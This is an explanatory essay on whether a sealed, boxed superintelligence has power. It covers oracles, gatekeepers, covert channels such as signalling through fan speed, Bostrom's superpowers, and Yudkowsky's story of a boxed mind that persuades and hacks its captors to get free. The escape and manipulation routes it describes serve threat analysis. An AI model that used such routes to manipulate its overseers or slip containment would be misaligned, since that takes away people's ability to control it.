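# Does intelligence confer power on a superintelligence that is isolated and needs human help to act?

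## What does it mean to say that a sealed superintelligence has no power?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), was "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

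Both wordings are only about thinking, so a system could meet either one without hands, money, legal rights or a connection to anything outside its room. Many researchers have proposed keeping such a system isolated for safety, which is usually called boxing. Alfonseca and colleagues describe boxing as physical or informational containment that limits a machine's sensors and its actuators (the parts with which it acts).

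A sealed superintelligence can change the world only through people who read its output and act on it. Some people think it has no power until people give it access to tools, money, networks or machines. Others think a large enough advantage in thinking gives it real influence through whatever contact remains. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because they may imagine different ways of isolating it and may also mean different things by "power".

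### Degrees of isolation

A sealed system, in the strict sense, can act on the world only through what people do in response to its output. Any path by which that output can affect the world is a channel, whether a single indicator light or an internet connection.

The tightest seal allows no output at all. Alfonseca and colleagues picture the machine in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. Nobody in the debate thinks such a machine could do much to anyone, though some doubt that engineers could build a perfect seal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Reading the machine's logs, for example, would give it a channel to the people outside.

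If people loosen the seal slightly and let the system answer yes-or-no questions, it becomes an oracle, a sealed system used only to answer questions. Each answer carries one bit of information, and the person asking chooses the question. But twenty answers can single out one possibility among 2^20, or a little over a million.

Letting the system send free text to one person is a much bigger step, because it can then choose its words, leave things out, and raise subjects that nobody asked about. This is the classic "AI box", which LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* defines as a confined computer with no outside contact except limited communication with a human liaison. The liaison is called a gatekeeper and can decide to give the system access.

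A superintelligence that sends text to many users is still technically sealed, since people carry out every action. A lone gatekeeper could block it by refusing to act, but if its text reaches a million users, it needs only a few of them to act, and no single person sees all the output.

Once people give the system access to tools and networks, it is no longer sealed. It can run code on other machines, send messages or spend money without a person carrying out each step.

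In *Risks and mitigation strategies*, Stuart Armstrong judges oracles "strictly safer" than AI systems with general freedom to act. He adds that people could still fall for traps and social engineering, or come to depend on the oracles' answers.

All of these are channels that somebody designed. Computer security has an older literature on the ones that nobody did. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, traces it to Butler Lampson, who in 1973 posed the problem of confining a program so that it can pass information to no other program except its caller. Lampson separated legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert channels, which the designers never meant to carry information. Yampolskiy's example is a program that controls its processor's cooling fan and varies the speed to send Morse code. (Something outside must still pick the signal up.)

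One of Lampson's rules requires operators to confine any untrusted program that a confined program calls. This is awkward for any AI box with a human gatekeeper, because she is a little like the untrusted program. Nobody confines her after she reads the output, so she can go home and talk to her colleagues.

### The villain in the can

The "no power" view has a nickname from fiction, *Sealed Evil in a Can*. TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, uses this name for a villain whom some ancient people locked away instead of killing. Common reasons are that the imprisonment is a punishment, that the heroes refuse to kill, or that the villain was too strong to kill but could be sealed away with a spell. The villain does nothing while the can stays shut, and the danger begins when somebody opens it.

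In fiction, somebody usually opens the seal. It may be an ambitious lesser villain who hopes for a reward, a miner who digs too deep, or a hero whom the prisoner has deceived. In the Russian tale of Koschei the Deathless, Marya keeps the sorcerer in her dungeon under twelve chains, and ten years later her husband finds him and frees him by accident. A rare exception is *Garfield: His 9 Lives*, where the kitten and his owner decide out of loyalty to leave the forbidden crystal box alone. These stories are not evidence about real seals because, as TV Tropes notes, a writer who never meant to release the monster would presumably not have mentioned it.

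Applied to AI, the nickname stands for the position that a sealed superintelligence has no power until humans give it access. The comparison is loose in two ways. People can switch a computer off, so they would keep a sealed superintelligence running because they wanted something from it, a motive the ancient sealers did not have. The villain in the story had also destroyed kingdoms before anyone shut it away, while a system that has been in a box since its first day has no such record.

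The wiki also has a name for a can that does not shut tightly, the "Leaking Can of Evil". In one crossover story, an archaeologist damages the seal on a monster just enough to wake it, and the monster starts to manipulate events from inside. The other camp expects roughly the same of a superintelligence with a text terminal.

### Three meanings of "power"

"Power" can mean at least three things. One is holding resources, such as money, land, weapons or machines. Another is being able to get others to act, as a trusted adviser can even without a budget or staff. A third is authority. People obey a judge because they think the judge is entitled to give the order, whether or not they find it persuasive.

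A sealed superintelligence holds no resources, since other people own the computer and pay for the electricity. It also starts with no authority, although it could acquire some. If a hospital required doctors to follow the superintelligence's recommendations, it would have authority inside that hospital. The dispute is over whether it can get others to act, because any output that people read and use might lead them to act.

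Power, in a sense that covers all three, is the ability to bring about outcomes one aims at, including outcomes others would have prevented. Granted power is power that lasts only while other people choose to obey, trust or supply whoever has it. Any power a sealed system has is granted power. But so is nearly all of a prime minister's power, and nobody concludes that prime ministers are powerless. Saying that a sealed system has only the power people grant it is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it has no power, though the two are easily confused.

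It is also easy to confuse lacking an ability with lacking the chance to use it. A pianist in a cell with no piano can't play tonight but is still a pianist. The same is true of the villain in the can, and might be true of a superintelligence under total isolation. Whether to call this "no power" or "dormant power" is mostly a choice of words while the isolation is total, but the distinction matters once the superintelligence has some channel to the outside.

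### The sealed-can argument

In premise form the argument is short.

1. A system can affect the world only through a channel.
2. Humans control every channel of a sealed system.
3. So a sealed system has only the power that humans give it.

The conclusion that the system has "no power until humans grant access" also requires the premise that people give it nothing when they merely read and use its output.

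Callahan defends a similar position, without using the nickname, in the personal essay *Why AGI Will Not directly lead to the destruction...*. The essay opens with a person tied to a pole among flesh-eating beetles. The victim knows everything about beetles but dies anyway because they have no free hand. Callahan concludes that power comes from threats of violence in the real world, not from knowledge alone.

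The picture is persuasive because beetles "cannot be reasoned with", so it fits a machine with no output but not one that writes to a gatekeeper who can read its messages. Callahan's main argument is about systems that do reach people. Callahan grants that such a superintelligence's entire power would likely come from its ability to manipulate humans, but thinks this ability would be worth little because people rarely work well together in groups, they distrust strangers who ask for help, and learning what persuades them takes trial and error at human speed. Even politicians with professional polling find it hard to win power by persuasion. These are empirical claims about people. Callahan also assumes that the system is at first no more intelligent than a large research organization, which the other camp would not grant.

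The second premise, about control, is the one to question. One difficulty is that the superintelligence might use covert channels. Another is that a gatekeeper who can always shut a channel may not be able to let only the harmless output through it.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no filter could do this perfectly. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. Suppose a procedure could always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each showed that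 no general procedure can do that, so a perfect harm-checking procedure cannot exist.

The proof rules out a general filter that blocks all harmful output while keeping all the benefit, which is less than the paper's title suggests. As *On Controllability of AI* notes, the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. A filter could still block everything it can't confirm is safe, though it would also block plenty of harmless output. The proof also doesn't apply to a machine with no output.

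### The leverage argument

The opposing view, which can be called the leverage position, is that the system's greater intelligence gives it influence through any channel that makes it useful.

1. A system is useful only if its output changes what people do, so a useful system must have a channel.
2. A channel that changes what people do carries influence.
3. The more able the system, the more influence it gets from the same channel.
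4. So a useful superintelligence has real influence while it is still sealed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early version as a dialogue between two people. The first suggests keeping an AI in "sealed hardware" with a single communications channel to its programmers. The second replies that the amount of security on the box is beside the point, because "Humans are not secure." The first cannot see how mere talk could make someone release the system against their will, and gets the answer, "It would make you want to let it out." On this view the gatekeeper's will is one of the things the output acts on, so nobody can count it as a fixed part of the wall. (Yudkowsky later tried this out in role-play, as the AI.)

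The argument doesn't depend on trickery, though. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain that readers often miss this. They imagine a system that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its makers hope to get miraculous new technology. To build it, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Even if she follows every rule and never opens the box, she becomes the system's arms and legs.

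There is a gap here too, because a system can have influence without having power. A thermometer influences what millions of people wear, but it has no power because it has no aims and can't push back when people ignore it. For influence to become power, the system must have aims of its own and be able to steer what people do towards them, even when those people would have objected had they understood. The third premise has to establish most of this, and it looks weakest for the narrowest channels. If the system can only answer yes or no, greater ability doesn't give it more answers to choose from. If it can write free text, it is much harder to say how far it could steer people.

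### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, and *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists what each would be for. Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. This standard is far higher than outperforming the best human, and a system could be a superintelligence by the usual definitions without meeting it.

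The right-hand column sorts the six by channel, which Bostrom does not do, and gives the minimum a sealed system would need to use each one.

| Superpower | What it would be for | Channel it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | None, if it can rewrite its own code on the hardware it has; people must supply new chips or data |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | None to form a plan; to carry it out, whatever channel the plan relies on |
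| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, encouraging a course of action | Text to one gatekeeper; many users give it more chances |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | A connection to other computers, a flaw in the box, or people who run its code outside |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Text or designs, plus people with laboratories and factories |
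| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over | Customers for its work, and someone to hold and spend the money for it |

Of the abilities Nick Bostrom lists in *Superintelligence*, intelligence amplification and strategizing can go on entirely inside the machine, and while they do, nothing outside changes. A good seal hampers hacking most. It does far less against social manipulation, which strictly requires only a reader, and this is presumably why gatekeepers take up so much of this literature. People would build the system for technology research and economic productivity, so its owners would be most eager to open channels for those. Whether abilities like these add up to power is a further question. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

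### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that a superintelligence needs some channel to the outside world to act. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would have no effect on the world if its computers were buried under a dozen meters of concrete and nobody was allowed near them. Callahan, on the other side, accepts that a disembodied system would work through people if it worked at all. They largely agree about how such a system could act, but disagree about what the people would do.

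Suppose an oracle gives its gatekeeper the design for a new drug. On the sealed-can view, she decides what happens next, and she is free to test the design, shelve it or destroy it. On the leverage view, she asked for the design because nobody could have produced it without the oracle, so she can't fully judge what it will do, and she also has sick patients and an impatient employer. Both views could be accurate, because a person can make every decision without determining what happens, as when a fraud victim personally signs every transfer. But many people hang up on fraudsters, and the need for a human decision is a real obstacle when the human is wary and has time to think.

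We can't tell from the definitions which kind of human the system would meet, or how much difference its ability would make. Does greater intelligence bring greater power in the cases we can check? How much could a mind work out without running its own experiments? Perhaps people could use an oracle safely if they took only checkable answers from it, meaning answers they can confirm without trusting the source. Would it still have influence then? How readily would a gatekeeper give in to persuasion, or to an honest offer of something she badly wants? Would the people in charge keep the system sealed once it became valuable, and if they unsealed it, would it still need them?

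## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

By some definitions, greater intelligence brings greater power regardless of the evidence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin just behind him. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

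The definition also has the odd implication that losing the means to act makes an agent less intelligent. A prime minister who loses an election can achieve far less the next day, and so would be less intelligent by this definition. Engineers could likewise make a superintelligence far less intelligent by disconnecting it from the network.

Defining "more able" as "better at getting what it wants" also assumes the leverage position's conclusion. One premise of that position is that a more able system gets more influence from the same channel. Under this definition, the premise means only that a system that gets more of what it wants gets more of what it wants. That would be true even if every gatekeeper ignored everything the system said, so we can't use it to predict how gatekeepers will behave.

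### Measuring intelligence separately

To ask whether greater intelligence brings greater power, we need a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on how much power its owner has. An exam is a crude example, since everyone gets the same questions, time and materials. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly excludes being better at "achieving objectives". A mind could be far more intelligent than anyone alive in this sense and gain no power from it.

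Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, suggest measuring a chess player's advantage in thinking by how many pieces the player can give up and still have an even game. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could start without a rook and still beat almost anyone who isn't a master. This measure is useful because it shows how far better thinking can make up for missing resources, and a sealed superintelligence would start with very few resources. But there is a limit to what thinking can make up for, since even the strongest player can't checkmate anyone with only a king.

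The answer also depends on which tasks count as thinking. Patel considers a narrower definition, skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, and finds that it has little to do with power. He notes that physicists don't run the world, and suspects that extreme power may be more closely related to height than to this kind of intelligence. Yudkowsky had already criticized such narrow definitions in his essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He wrote that people equate intelligence with book-smarts and object that success also takes charisma, overlooking that charisma comes from the brain too.

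A fair list of cognitive tasks should include social ones, but it can end up including tasks that already amount to power. Carlsmith identifies the AI systems that worry him by their skill at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", including persuasion and political strategy. That is a reasonable way to decide which systems to worry about. But if superintelligence is defined this way, the conclusion that it would be powerful is already part of the definition.

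The definition of "power" can also settle the question in advance. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows Carlsmith in using the word for roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, as money does. Intelligence helps in this way, so by this definition a superintelligence has power even when isolated in a Faraday cage. A stricter definition, the ability to bring about outcomes that others would have prevented, leaves the question open.

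### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence brings power by imagining how a skeptic might have judged early humans before their rise. Predators have claws, prey have shells and venom, and no weapon has ever brought a permanent victory. The skeptic sees little promise in humans, or "Squishy Things", whose fingers are too weak to break a tree. They would need steel to cut stone, but they can't excrete steel, and their bodies can't get nearly hot enough to melt metal. The skeptic finds the idea of them altering DNA beyond ridiculous. The skeptic is wrong each time, because humans could think their way from one tool to the next.

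Yudkowsky responds to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money. He points out that humans used their intelligence to invent both guns and money. He therefore questions the assumption that an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet unless a programmer first built it a robot body.

But an AI on the Internet isn't sealed, and neither were the Squishy Things. Their fingers were weak, but they could pick up a stone, hit it against another stone and see what happened, and they had thousands of generations to do it. The story is good evidence that poor tools can be enough to start from, but it isn't evidence about a mind with no tools. The example of money slightly helps the other side. Yudkowsky says money exists because people keep believing in it, and that bees won't sell you honey for an electronic funds transfer. A sealed system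 that invented its own currency couldn't buy anything with it until some person agreed to accept it.

Carlsmith makes a more cautious version of the argument. He points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as evidence that humans control their surroundings far more than any other species does, and he thinks something about human minds is central to the explanation. Some people also argue that chimpanzees now depend on human decisions because humans are more intelligent, and that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. And a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

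The writer David Chapman criticizes the same weakness much more strongly in *Better without AI*. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, apparently through cultural evolution. He adds that the jump in power that began with the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from better brains.

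Chapman overstates the first part. Long before anyone farmed, people had reached Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. The rest seems right, but it doesn't really contradict Carlsmith, because they are explaining different things. Brains hardly changed between the Stone Age and the steam engine, so they can't explain why people had steam engines in 1800 and not before. Chimpanzees had just as long and built up nothing comparable, and the obvious candidate explanation for that is the difference in brains (a human brain has about three times the mass). Intelligence seems to be necessary for the kind of culture that produces power.

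If human power comes mostly from culture, a genius who grew up alone in a forest would gain very little from their intelligence. A perfectly sealed superintelligence that had never seen human writing would be worse off still, because it wouldn't even have physical surroundings to learn from or use. But nobody proposes to build that. AI systems learn from an enormous body of human writing, so a sealed one would start with much of what the lone genius lacks. If its hardware had room, it could also run many copies of itself, which could work together somewhat as colleagues do.

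An isolated superintelligence would still lack whatever part of culture isn't in books. Reading about a steel mill doesn't give anyone steel, and a legal code is useless without a court that will hear the case. On Chapman's view, this missing part is most of what makes people powerful, which supports the sealed-can position. But that support holds only while the system can't write to anyone. People pass on culture largely by talking and writing to each other, and a system that sends text to a gatekeeper takes part in this, as an author does. Whether the gatekeeper treats it as a great authority or a crank, it is connected to the culture that Chapman considers the main source of human power.

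### Mayors, chief executives and doctors

Comparisons between people have an advantage over comparisons between species, because some countries have tested nearly everyone and kept the results. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) identified everyone who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden from 1982 to 2010, more than 200,000 people, and matched the men to their military enlistment tests. About 90 percent of Swedish men born from 1951 to 1980 went through enlistment, usually at 18, before university could affect their scores. They had reason to try hard, since better results led to better postings.

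The written test covered problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension, and the researchers treat the result as an IQ score. The score runs from 1 to 9, with a population average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9. A psychologist also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score based on traits such as initiative, perseverance and tolerance of stress. The psychologist had already seen the written result, so the two scores aren't fully independent.

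The averages for 2011, with earnings in thousands of kronor a year, were as follows.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councilors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
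| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Within politics and within business, intelligence and power rise together. Mayors score higher on cognitive tests than councilors, members of parliament score higher than mayors, and chief executives score higher the bigger the company. Family background explains only part of this, since the gap in scores between elected politicians and their brothers is 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population.

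The pattern doesn't hold across professions. Doctors have the highest cognitive scores in the table, but heads of large companies earn three times as much. Economists outscore mayors, but mayors run schools, child care and care for the elderly. Dal Bó and colleagues remark that academics are smart but lack leadership, which fits the economists but not the doctors, who score slightly above the mayors on leadership too. Most of the doctors presumably chose medicine because they wanted to practice it. The table shows what people with various abilities ended up doing, so we can't tell from it how much power the doctors would have won if they had sought it.

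The link between ability and income is weak too. Among Swedish men, cognitive scores have a correlation of only 0.17 with a measure of earning power (on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). That figure slightly understates the link, because the researchers had already removed the effects of age, education, sector and place, and brighter men get more education. But even after a generous correction, other factors would still explain much of the difference in earning power. Barak and Edelman reprint some of these figures in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* to support their view that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range planning.

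Patel has a simpler explanation for why the cleverest people aren't in charge. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Other people grant nearly all of this power, and they have no obligation to grant it to someone who is good at solving puzzles.

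The LessWrong essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* compares having such power to holding a key. A billionaire can move money because a bank has set up its systems to respond to the billionaire's password and signature, while someone far cleverer who doesn't know the password can't. On this account, intelligence is the ability to get through doors that nobody meant you to open, as a hacker sometimes does with great effort. The essay leaves open whether any individual in history has risen very far, very fast, this way alone, but says a mind with a big enough advantage might.

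The same essay suggests that in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. If P is power and k is its growth rate, then dP/dt = kP, which gives P(t) = P(0)·e^(kt). If intelligence raises k, it greatly increases the later power of anyone who starts with even a little, but it doesn't help anyone who starts with none, because P(t) stays at zero when P(0) is zero. Power isn't really a single quantity, so I wouldn't rely on the equation.

 

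A sealed system's initial power, P(0), is whatever its first readers give it by taking its output seriously. The sealed-can position is right if P(0) is exactly zero. A useful system would start with more than zero, and how fast its power grows would then matter.

### Minds outside the human range

The Swedish table and Patel's physicists provide almost no evidence about how powerful a superintelligence would be. Every average in the table lies within about 1.2 standard deviations of the population mean. The top grade on the test covers the top 4 percent of men, so it doesn't even distinguish a good engineering student from the most brilliant person in Sweden.

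Intelligence could also have a large effect on power even if the two are only weakly correlated among humans. Suppose a person's power is P = 0.2·I + E, where I is intelligence, E is everything else, such as connections, ambition and luck, and both have a standard deviation of 1 among people. The correlation between intelligence and power is then about 0.2, and intelligence explains only about 4 percent of the differences in power. But a mind 50 standard deviations above the average in intelligence would get 10 points of power from its intelligence alone, far more than any human could get from connections, ambition or luck.

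But the straight line is only an assumption. In a second society, intelligence might help up to 3 standard deviations above the mean and add nothing after that. Only about one person in 740 is above that point, so this society's records would look almost the same as the first's. Yet the mind at 50 would get only 0.6 points from its intelligence there, and any moderately lucky politician could match it.

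Every man in the Swedish records had a body, a legal identity and the right to open a bank account, so we also can't use the data to estimate the effect of lacking them. A sealed superintelligence would be far above the human range in intelligence and far below it in these other respects, so we can't predict its power from a pattern found among these men. Similarly, walking speed hardly predicts which pedestrian reaches the next town first, because setting off early matters more. We can't infer from this how fast a car would get there, or whether it could cross a river that has no bridge.

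This evidence therefore supports neither the sealed-can position nor the leverage position. Physicists don't run the world, but that doesn't show that a superintelligence wouldn't. The modest rise in intelligence from councilors to members of parliament is also too little to show that power keeps growing with intelligence far beyond the human range.

A few AI systems do surpass the human range, though only in narrow fields. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), another LessWrong essay, recounts that after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the human had nothing left to add. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for years to prove. Chess programs have gained no power over chess players, who can turn them off. But a chess program is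 a poor stand-in for a superintelligence, because it has no aims outside the game and no skill at anything else.

### Nations and firms

Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, thinks the effect of intelligence shows up in groups. Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, reports that within a country, an extra 15 IQ points are associated with wages about 15 percent higher, perhaps less. Between countries, an extra 15 points of average IQ are associated with productivity 150 percent higher, or 2.5 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, the national effect is about six and a half times the individual one. Jones's own early estimate, which Robin Hanson quotes on his blog, was about six. In *Hive Mind*, Jones calls this gap between the national and individual effects the "paradox of IQ".

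Jones's explanation is that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them, and the 2011 paper gives four ways this could happen:

- People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so a nation of them saves more and builds up more capital.
- They cooperate more in experimental games where players meet repeatedly, and institutions that create wealth depend on trust.
- Some valuable products are so delicate that one worker's mistake ruins the whole thing, so small differences in skill lead to large differences in output.
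- They appear more likely to support free trade and markets, which Jones regards as policies that create prosperity.

This evidence is less solid than the precise figures make it look. Jones's national averages come from the psychologist Richard Lynn, who collected them with two coauthors from published studies, some of which tested whatever typical classrooms were available. Higher scores may also be a result of wealth rather than a cause of it. A review of *Hive Mind* (2016) on the blog Bayesian Investor points out that IQ scores have risen over time in a way that hints at this. The reviewer's best evidence for Jones's view is that Hong Kong and Taiwan already had high scores in the 1960s, before they were rich. Jones also describes studies linking lower scores in Asian children to lead, arsenic and poor nutrition, and poverty makes all of those more common.

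If Jones is even partly right, the gains from intelligence go largely to the people nearby. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while a Britain full of people like him built a global empire. An isolated superintelligence could easily be in the same position, with the company that owns its computer getting rich from its inventions.

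Patel concludes from this that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and that we shouldn't expect a single AI to outthink the world. This forecast is plausible, but it is about AI systems that people have already let out of isolation. A firm needs customers, contracts and a bank account. An isolated system could have those only through people acting for it, and those people could stop.

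A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay objects that the choice between a lone AI and a group is false, because thousands of nearly identical copies of a model could run at once and pursue the same goals. They could also combine talents that people rarely combine, such as a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for other people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI must be as solitary as a single human. It gives less support to the leverage position, because the spillovers in Jones's account work through savings, trade and government, and a thousand copies isolated together have no more access to those than one copy has.

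*AI is not normal technology* gives Patel a different answer. It argues that the most powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists instead. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and that power also takes courage and goals. This seems right about the powerful, but a sealed superintelligence is in the physicist's position, because somebody else does the hiring, sets the task and can end the contract. Physicists who advise presidents do sometimes change what presidents do, and the hiring argument shows at most that a sealed system could have roughly that kind of influence.

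### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they propose to split intelligence into two concepts, capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do when asked. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power is what matters for AI's effects.

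Narayanan and Kapoor don't take for granted that greater intelligence brings greater power, and they think many people assume it does without noticing. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay about the dispute, explains their view that people who fear superintelligence assume a more capable model is more or less automatically more powerful, and so worry only about how to keep control of it. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems can't wield power in the real world until people and institutions make certain choices.

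*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later restatement of the argument, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is the strongest general argument for the view that an isolated superintelligence would have little power. It applies best to an isolated system because, even if the system doubled its own intelligence, it would still have only the same text terminal to act through.

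The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale. The reply defends the idea that some minds are simply more intelligent than others, drawing on a satirical paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. That paper used similar arguments, such as the difficulty of saying whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. But a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Likewise, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

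AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of what happens is chance. AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable, but compares assuming that humans are already at the limit to learning that the fastest runner can do 25 miles an hour and guessing that this is also the speed of light.

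Both replies are convincing about capability, but they don't address the separate claim that capability needs something more before it becomes power. A person could accept the point about Mozart and still think that Mozart, locked in a room, would depend on whoever has the key.

*AI is not normal technology* finds a more serious fault. Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools as part of people's own power, so they compare an AI with a human who also has AI. Any improvement in the AI then counts as an increase in the human's power, which, the essay argues, makes their claim true by construction. This is the reverse of Patel's problem, where defining intelligence as getting what you want makes a superintelligence powerful by definition. If everything an AI does counts as the power of the people using it, no AI can be powerful, even an oracle whose gatekeeper did everything it suggested for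 ten years.

Judging whether an isolated superintelligence has power requires asking whose aims the results serve, and whether the people involved could have got a different result if they had wanted one. External limits on what it can do therefore matter a great deal. AI Futures Project argues that once AI companies have superintelligence, they can use it on other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This may be possible, but people at the company would have to decide to send the advice and officials would have to decide to take it, so the limits would be lifted only where somebody chose to lift them.

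## How much can a sealed mind work out by thought alone?

Isolation deprives a system of feedback as well as the ability to act directly. An engineer who designs a pump can build it, see whether it leaks and fix the design. A sealed system learns whether its pump leaks only if somebody builds it and reports back. Its view of people's reactions is also limited. It can see how its gatekeeper answers a message, but not what she later tells her husband or what her employer then decides, unless someone tells it.

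A sealed superintelligence could still draw on human writing, which contains the results of an enormous number of experiments, and it could calculate and run simulations on its own computer. How much it could work out without new observations depends heavily on the subject.

### Large conclusions from little data

The best-known argument that a sealed mind could work out a great deal by thought alone is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every second, one star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, which conveys one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, by which time people have recorded 4,194,304 bits.

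Scientists notice that the message nearly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, and that neighboring groups of bits resemble each other, as they would in a picture. After years, two theories remain. One treats the message as a flat view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and it fits only the five-dimensional theory. By the fifth picture, the scientists know roughly what to expect.

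Much later, the humans work out that the senders are slow, rather dim aliens who are running humanity's universe as a simulation. The humans persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, break into the aliens' computers, and get an unsuspecting helper to mix the contents of some vials, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who represent an AI in a box.

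Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used hardly any of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more initial weight, roughly 2^(−L) for a program L bits long. A bit of evidence that rules out half of the competition doubles the odds of the true theory. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down could therefore overtake its rivals after about 1,000 bits of ideal evidence, far less than a small photograph contains. This shows how little evidence could be enough in theory, but no real system could follow the procedure because it needs infinite computing power.

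Code-breaking is a real case where a little data can rule out a huge number of possibilities. Suppose someone writes an English message and swaps each letter for another according to a fixed key. There are about 2^88 possible keys. But English is so predictable that each letter of the message supplies about 3 bits of evidence against the wrong keys, so about 30 letters are usually enough to leave only one. The codebreaker can recognize the right key without an experiment, because it turns the message into readable English.

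AI systems have become very good at working things out by thought alone. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an engineer named Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Church needed to learn very little about codes or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026 that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

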